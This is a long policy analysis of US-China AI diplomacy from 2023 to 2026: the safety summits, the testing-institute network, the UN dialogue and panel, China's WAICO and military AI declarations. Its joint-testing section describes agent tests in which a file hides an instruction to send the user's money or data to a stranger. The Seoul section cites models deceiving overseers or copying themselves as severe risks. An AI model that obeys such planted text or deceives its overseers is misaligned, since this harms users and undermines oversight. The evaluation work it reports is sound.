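American pressure probably reduced Chinese commercial hacking for a time. The decline began around the time of the first indictment and was steepest while the United States was threatening sanctions. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant and by then FireEye's chief executive, partly credited the embarrassment caused by the indictment and by his company's 2013 report. One of the groups in FireEye's review appeared to stop attacking American organisations altogether and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan instead. That looks more like a change of orders than better concealment.

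There is also good evidence that Chinese hackers became harder to detect. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes Chinese state hacking as stealthier and better coordinated than five years earlier. Hackers increasingly broke in through flaws in security and network equipment, hid behind networks that disguised their location, and used the victims' own software instead of malware that might give them away.

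Most of that change came after the decline, however, and so cannot easily explain it. FireEye found no coordinated change of methods up to mid-2016, and one group used the same tools and infrastructure for two years. FireEye's data would have missed the groups that hid best, though. The 2014 indictment named army officers, while the cases of 2018 involved the Ministry of State Security, which suggests some of the work passed to a more careful agency. The most likely account combines the two explanations, with pressure and the military reforms cutting back careless hacking for about two years before more skilful hackers took over some of the work.

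The promise probably did less than the threats that came before it. It mainly gave governments an agreed rule to cite when they later accused China. The threats may have lost force as relations worsened. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so Beijing had less to gain from restraint.

The 2015 wording would help little in the current dispute over the distillation of American models. Even if Beijing knew what Chinese companies were doing, as American agencies suspect, that would not mean it supported them. It is also debatable whether collecting a model's answers through a paid subscription counts as theft. A new rule would have to define how much copying is too much, and what a government must do when its companies exceed that limit.

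## China at the AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026

The United States settled the wording of a promise on commercial hacking with China before American allies asked China for the same promise. Britain, an American ally, acted first on the risks of frontier models by inviting both countries to a summit in November 2023, six months before American and Chinese officials held their first bilateral talks on AI. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits. The summits test whether a third country can get the United States and China to agree on something about AI.

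### Britain's disputed invitation

In September 2023, during a row about alleged Chinese spying in the House of Commons, the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China had been invited to Britain's AI safety summit. He said Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations", HuffPost UK reported.

Several senior members of Rishi Sunak's own party opposed his decision to invite China. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Truss, a former prime minister, asked him to cancel the invitation a week before the summit. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed there. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. Bob Seeley also wanted a tougher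 policy on China but thought the invitation was broadly good news. He accepted that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before talks had begun. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

The programme was a compromise between these positions. China could attend the first day, which was open to all invited governments, while the second was for a small group that Britain called "like-minded". On the first day Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). In his speech, he presented the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had launched two weeks earlier, China Daily reported.

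On the second day, Wu was missing from Britain's list of participants, the official handshakes and the group photograph. His ministry then announced that he had attended the meeting, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Britain would not comment. *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, a Reuters report reprinted by Kontan, gives possible reasons for the secrecy: Wu was junior to the others in the room, and Britain may have wanted to show a united front, because China did not support what the meeting agreed.

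In that agreement, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies, none of them Chinese, backed government testing of new models before and after release. Governments would work on testing with others that had "aligned interests" and share results where it was safe. The Chinese ministry declined to say why it had stayed out.

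### What both rivals signed at Bletchley

China and the United States both signed the summit's main text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), along with 26 other countries and the EU. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, either through misuse or because their developers fail to control them. It singles out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

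The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop their own policies for managing them, support an inclusive international research network and meet again in 2024. Each government could adapt its policies to "national circumstances". The declaration set no limits on models and gave nobody the right to check what signatories did. It contained very little that a government could violate, although Truss had feared that China would break its word.

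The Bletchley Declaration was valuable because it gave Beijing and Washington a shared description of the danger. Before the two governments had held any official talks on AI, both had endorsed the idea that developers might lose control of an advanced system. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold such talks. Mishra (2024), in *From Competition to Cooperation*, counts Bletchley among the contacts that led up to the first talks. It is hard to say how much Bletchley contributed, because officials were already preparing the Woodside meeting when Sunak opened his summit.

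### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley, the two rivals did not sign the same summit text again until New Delhi in 2026.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Backed | Did not back |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Not invited to the session |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
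| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that they again invited China only to the larger session, a meeting of ministers on the second day. China attended, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. But China did not sign the ministers' statement, which was signed by 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

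The ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration. In the text given in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), governments commit to promoting outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to work with companies and scientists to define when a risk becomes severe. Examples included a model that gives real help to somebody making a biological weapon and a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself without permission. The statement also gave national AI safety institutes a central role, which may have made it less attractive to Beijing because China did not have one.

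The Seoul summit began to widen the agenda by adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that this diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. France went further by calling its meeting the AI Action Summit, and its officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics. When the summit opened in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

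The broader agenda suited China better. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who was far more senior than Wu, and signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with about 60 other countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain, which had brought China into the summits fifteen months earlier, said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. Vice President Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states.

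India's meeting, the AI Impact Summit, concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, nonetheless said that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

China and the United States could both sign the New Delhi text partly because it committed them to so little on dangerous models. China has long wanted summits to discuss development, and the Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed their own statement favouring a pro-growth approach in June 2026. A host that wants both signatures can get them by leaving safety vague, as India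 did. Britain, however, got both on a text about catastrophic risk at Bletchley, when the Biden administration was in office and shared Britain's concern.

### A testing network without China

The more technical work moved to a group that China has never joined. At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the first two government institutes for AI safety. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU declared that such institutes should cooperate, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) names the founders as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

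In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presented the change as a return to the science of measurement and said Britain would coordinate the group. The United States had already renamed its institute that June. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, originally the AI Safety Institute) describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network still had the same ten members as at the start.

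The network's main joint activity is running the same tests in several countries to see whether the results agree. The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. One part, led by Singapore, covered about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In the third kind, the agent could do harm that nobody intended. For example, it might have to post a list of messages, one of which included a password. It passed if it left the password out or asked what to do.

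The agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks, and neither model did better than about 57 per cent in any language, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In an earlier exercise based on conversation, the best scores had reached about 99 per cent, although the models and topics were different. The testers also tried using other AI models to mark the results, but their marks differed from those of human markers on roughly a quarter of the tasks and were usually too lenient.

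In the second part, British, EU and Australian testers measured how well two openly available models could hack. They changed one setting at a time, such as how many attempts an agent got. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on each task produced almost no extra successes. But software faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. Two governments that disagreed about how dangerous a model was would have to rule out such faults before accusing each other of bad faith.

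The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in this exercise or in the second one, a test of safety rules in different languages that the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes. So a group of American allies has been developing these methods largely without the United States, which makes the strongest models, and without China.

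### Whether to let a Chinese institute in

In a document presented at a side event of the Paris summit, CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, called for safety institutes around the world to share good practice, with the UN as the central forum. It also called for early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks. The network of institutes was an obvious place to start sharing, but China has not joined it.

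One argument for admitting China to the joint testing network is that the Bletchley signatories, China included, promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network. Companies and governments in many countries also use Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, and agreed methods would make it easier to compare Chinese test results with those from other countries. The joint exercises are mostly about method, and the network publishes what it learns, so a Chinese tester who took part in the password task would learn little beyond what is already in the report.

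CnAISDA's structure is one obstacle to its joining the network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA does not test models, so admitting it would in practice mean admitting its member organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the American Entity List.

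Security is a stronger objection to admitting China. Members might share less with one another, especially their hacking tests, if China joined. The United States might also leave, and the other members would be worse off with China in its place. American officials were sceptical of technical cooperation with China even before the recent accusations of distillation, and some members of Congress proposed laws to restrict joint AI research.

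Partial membership might avoid some of these problems. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons or hacking. The network could apply the same distinction by inviting Chinese testers to the language and fraud exercises but not the cyber ones. Singapore would be a natural go-between, since it leads much of the joint testing and has already worked with the Beijing academy on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

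Chinese laboratories can also use the network's methods without belonging to it, much as Beijing copied the nuclear suppliers' list years before it joined their group. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. But in July 2026, Tanner and colleagues note, a Chinese government research institute launched its own initiative, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and resources for evaluating models. If it attracts many members, two groups of countries could measure the same models in different ways.

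### A scientific report with Chinese advisers

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international report on the state of the science. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) records that Britain commissioned the international report from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*.

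Chinese experts took part throughout. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that arranges discussions of AI safety, was one of the writers. Because scientists whom Beijing listens to had helped assess the evidence on loss of control and biological weapons, Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss that evidence as an American or British view. The experts' participation did not commit the Chinese government to the findings.

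Some disagreement on the science still remains. In an article about CnAISDA's launch, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and its public champion, disagreed with Bengio about models that anyone can download. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that criminals might find such models easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people spot problems. Many of China's leading companies release their models openly, so Beijing has a commercial stake in the issue.

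### Allied governments' own talks with Beijing

Some allies have also raised AI with China directly. The EU discussed it with Zhang Guoqing at a digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023. When Xi visited Paris in May 2024, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI, in which China said it was ready to take part in the summit France was planning. Zhang's attendance and China's signature the following February are the clearest results of any of these contacts.

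Britain had a good opportunity to build on Bletchley. When its foreign secretary, David Lammy, went to Beijing in October 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) suggested three subjects for cooperation, taken from a joint statement by Western and Chinese scientists: preparing for AI emergencies, agreeing on safety conditions that a model must meet before its developers go further, and funding research into verification. Singer thought cooperation on them was unlikely to make Chinese models more capable, but advised Britain to screen every technical exchange for that risk.

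Singer and colleagues say the British institute has approached Chinese organisations, but they expected CnAISDA to have trouble finding foreign institutes willing to test models with it. The exception is Singapore, an American partner but not a treaty ally, which has done red-teaming with the Beijing academy. Such conversations are politically easier for America's allies than for Washington, but the allies have less to offer. Most of the strongest models belong to American companies, so a British official can promise Beijing little about how those companies will behave.

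### What Chinese companies did afterwards

At the Seoul summit, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and when it would hold a model back. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined a few days before the Paris meeting.

AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American group that evaluates models, includes them among six signatories without a published framework. France's Mistral and the American company Inflection were also among the six, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies. But 12 companies had published frameworks, including all the leading American developers.

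More Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published commitments signed by 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be transparent about the models' capabilities and set up internal safety teams. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the wording closely follows the Seoul text. Companies that would not sign a list published by the British government were willing to make similar promises at home under their own ministry's oversight.

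In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on some of these risks, such as a model's ability to deceive its overseers. The tests do not require any company to delay a release.

Singer and colleagues link these developments to the Bletchley summit. They argue that the creation of British and American institutes gave a group of well-connected Chinese experts a model to copy and gave Beijing a reason to support them, since China would otherwise have had no one to send. These experts had worried about AI for years, and a science ministry committee was already calling in 2021 for humans to keep control of it, so the summits probably strengthened a debate that had already begun in China. Official support for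 the experts may owe more to a wish to take part in international discussions than to fear of the technology. Even the association's name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

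## The UN dialogue and China's new AI organisation

China needs no invitation to discuss AI at the United Nations, whereas it could attend the AI safety summits only on each host's terms, which at Seoul kept it out of the leaders' session. Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote, and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks there for "the Group of 77 and China". Beijing can therefore count on a sympathetic majority for much of its position on AI. Other countries can outvote the United States in the Assembly and have begun to do so on AI.

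### Two resolutions in 2024

For a few months in 2024, the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI.

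Each text reflected its author's concerns. The American text called on governments not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese text called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which sounded like a complaint about American chip controls. Neither was binding, and both left out military AI, which the Assembly votes on separately, so each country could co-sponsor its rival's text without giving up much.

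In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, committing themselves to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 set out how both would work. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), neither can produce binding law, and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### A panel that Washington voted against

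The consensus had gone by the time the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve for three years from February 2026. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the idea of a panel but suspected that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest.

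The United States objects to the panel partly on principle, because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and a UN panel looks like a first step towards it. There are also practical objections, since most of the knowledge about frontier models sits inside a few companies and a vote among governments is an odd way to choose scientists. But the UN picked the candidates through an open call and an independent review of more than 2,600 applicants, and members serve in a personal capacity. Britain and the EU both stressed that the panel's credibility would depend on its independence. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

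The panel published a preliminary report about a week before the Geneva meeting. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

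The panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and found that most were voluntary and concentrated in companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This makes the report harder for Washington or Beijing to dismiss as interference, but it also means the panel will not propose the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that Chinese and Western experts have both called for.

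### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, academics and campaigners. The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

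That result helps to explain both rivals' attitudes. Most UN member states have no frontier laboratory and want to know how they will get access to the technology. China offers them free models and training. An American official who came to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks would find more interest among campaigners than among ambassadors, and would also hear a lot about restrictions on who can buy chips.

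The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to the meeting. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030.

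The main product was a proposal called "Dialogue of Dialogues". The UN would connect the many existing initiatives on AI, and smaller coalitions of countries could go ahead on particular problems without waiting for everyone. Costa Rica suggested that the first target, for 2027, be shared terms, comparable risk categories, multilingual tests and incident reports that different countries' systems can read. Chatham House considers this approach useful for countries outside the rivalry, but says the approach cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

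A shared format for incident reports might still help both of them with their new incident channel. If dozens of other countries already used it, they wouldn't have to argue over whose draft to adopt.

The Geneva dialogue produced no treaty or joint commitments on frontier models. At a private discussion later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers, several participants were positive overall about the dialogue because it had given governments from the Global South their first real chance to influence the debate. Others found the dialogue abstract. It is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, and by then the UN will have a new Secretary-General who may care less about it.

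Participants also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving downloadable models. That month the two governments agreed on an incident channel, but they negotiated it without the UN.

### From an initiative to an organisation

China's own programme began with the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and Beijing still uses the text. When a UN commission on science and technology asked for contributions in late 2025, China (2025) submitted the initiative, which calls for giving development and security equal weight.

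A capacity-building plan followed in 2024, according to India's World. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a thirteen-point road map. Xinhua's English text of *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good". Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted WAICO that November at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

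Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue closed. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China while Guterres watched. The next day Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference, his first appearance there in person. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

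China calls the UN the "main channel" but has founded a separate body, WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global notes that it operates outside the UN system. This arrangement gives China advantages that the General Assembly cannot. The headquarters and secretariat will be in Shanghai, the first members are countries that accepted a Chinese invitation, and the United States is not a member and so cannot demand a vote.

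### What the WAICO agreement provides

According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for its development, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build capacity, align their strategies, rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. It should also promote "convergence" with the UN process and work with other international organisations.

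The purposes thus include addressing risk, but none of the listed functions mentions testing models or responding to accidents. Of these functions, Western critics worry most about the alignment of rules and standards, because a country that has built its hospitals or power grid around one set of standards will find it expensive to change.

The organisation's two organs are a Council of all the members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a meeting and must try to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. So no single country has a veto, not even China, whereas the consensus rule for nuclear suppliers gave each of them one.

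| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes that carry a decision, if only that many attend and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

The agreement setting up the organisation enters into force after only three ratifications. China and two other countries could then start work, and until more countries ratified, China and one of the others could hold a meeting and adopt a decision. The Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations. Magliveras thinks that the low threshold was meant to get the organisation running early, and that its future will be in doubt if few other countries ratify.

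Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese technology firm could therefore pay for a training programme in a country where it hopes to sell. Members may leave with at least a year's notice.

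### Who has joined

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese technical standards, lists all 37 signatories as of early August:

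| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
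| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

No member of the G7 or the EU is on the list, and neither is India. But the group extends beyond China's friends. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all keep their distance from both China and the United States, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that China has never joined.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO still needed two more ratifications to exist legally.

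### A service for poor countries or a bloc for China

The case for WAICO starts from the panel's figures. If two countries hold 90 per cent of the largest supercomputers' computing power, other countries depend on technology they do not control, and few other organisations offer them much help. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. Analysts at CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, see WAICO as strengthening the Global South's voice in AI governance.

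These promises are concrete but small. The 5,000 places would give each of the 37 signatories other than China about 27 a year if divided evenly among them, but China has offered the places to developing countries generally. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, suspects that WAICO mostly puts a single name on aid that China already gives country by country. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she adds that WAICO may still appeal to governments that have watched the US repeatedly change its rules on foreign access to models. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO an exercise in optics, and thought that China had helped developing countries more by releasing its models openly than through diplomacy.

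Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, is much more pessimistic in the same CEIAS collection. He argues that WAICO will make China's approach to AI, including state control of information, seem normal, and that officials trained in Shanghai would take this approach home and defend it in more important bodies. He sees Serbia's signature as a warning to Europe, because a European state has given the organisation early legitimacy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing wants to set the rules for AI now that its models are catching up.

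Commerce may be as important as ideology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls WAICO a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI systems. She thinks Chinese attempts to found technology organisations have not usually done well, but that this offer is more attractive than most to countries that cannot afford the best American models. She would want to see a broader membership before calling WAICO a success.

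The two readings are compatible. A ministry in Zambia may benefit from a Chinese model and a Chinese training course, and then find it natural to adopt Chinese standards. Blablová expects norms to spread this way, more through equipment and software than through documents. If so, the text of the agreement is a poor guide to WAICO's influence, and critics should pay more attention to the contracts that follow.

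Grateful WAICO members could also support China at the UN. The 38 signatories make up a fifth of the General Assembly, although most of them probably sided with China on development issues before they signed. Magliveras goes further and imagines the UN's scientific panel drafting legal rules for AI with WAICO's work as a main basis. That seems unlikely, since the panel's co-chairs will not even make recommendations.

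WAICO could do some good for safety. Blablová cites studies in which leading Chinese models were easier to trick into harmful behaviour than comparable Western ones, and the organisation's members are likely to use those models widely. If their governments asked for better testing, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to listen. Xi's speech in Shanghai was also his first known mention of losing control of AI systems specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies. She doubts he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. Party writers use "control" to cover many other things, including politics.

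### The choice for American allies

Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the Council decides whether to admit it. An American ally that joined could object to standards that favoured Chinese suppliers and press for work on testing, but it would seldom win a vote. If all six American allies in the G7 joined, WAICO would have 44 members, and blocking a decision at a full meeting would take 15 votes. The six would need nine more votes from countries that China had invited first. They would also be paying into an organisation that Washington regards as a rival and giving Beijing the Western signatures it lacks.

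Observing is a smaller commitment than joining. SESEC notes that the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, so Britain or the EU could in principle see draft standards early without endorsing them. Whether observers will see anything useful depends on rules of procedure that do not exist yet. An ally could reasonably wait for those rules before applying, but the drawback is that the first members will write them. Still, if WAICO produced a sensible standard, say for labelling AI-generated images, allies could use it without becoming members, much as China copied the missile-technology regime's export list without joining the regime.

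Ignoring WAICO makes sense if it turns out to be mostly ceremonial. But if the allies ignore it, they risk having nothing to offer countries that want affordable models and trained staff. Guterres has said that the UN will soon propose a fund for AI development, and more than 20 countries, including China, already belong to a UN network for capacity-building. The allies could use both to help the same countries without going through WAICO, if they were willing to pay.

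The United States has chosen to compete, and its State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths among friendly countries. It had 24 signatories, including the EU and Germany, after a second summit in June 2026. Funding is modest so far, with three planned awards of between $1 million and $50 million. One project will test a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

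Several participants in the July discussion asked what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has published no framework or road map. Many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of one from Anthropic. An American alternative to WAICO will not persuade Kenya or Indonesia if even US partners are unsure they can rely on access to American models.

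Some participants also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would split the world into two camps on AI. But Kazakhstan signed up to both, Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and its president has offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia.

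## Military AI: voluntary declarations and the Geneva weapons talks

WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Governments discuss military AI elsewhere. Since 2023 the United States and some of its partners have drawn up voluntary principles and invited every willing state to endorse them. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers, have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Any one of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision.

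### Voluntary texts and who endorsed them

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it pledge to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. No one monitors whether they keep these commitments. The original version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Washington dropped that passage before other states began to endorse the declaration in November.

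The Netherlands launched a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same city that February. South Korea hosted the second summit and Spain the third. Each produced its own voluntary text.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
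| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 40 by late February | No | No |

The Hague text was easy for China to accept because it described the opportunities and risks of military AI in general terms and invited governments to develop national policies, which China was already doing. China endorsed it less than two weeks after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, so bad relations with the United States do not by themselves stop China from endorsing such texts.

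American officials wrote the Political Declaration and then asked other countries to sign it. China had long complained about missile-export rules that other countries drew up without it. China probably objected more to who wrote the declaration than to what it said, since any competent army would want to test its systems and be able to turn them off, as the declaration recommends.

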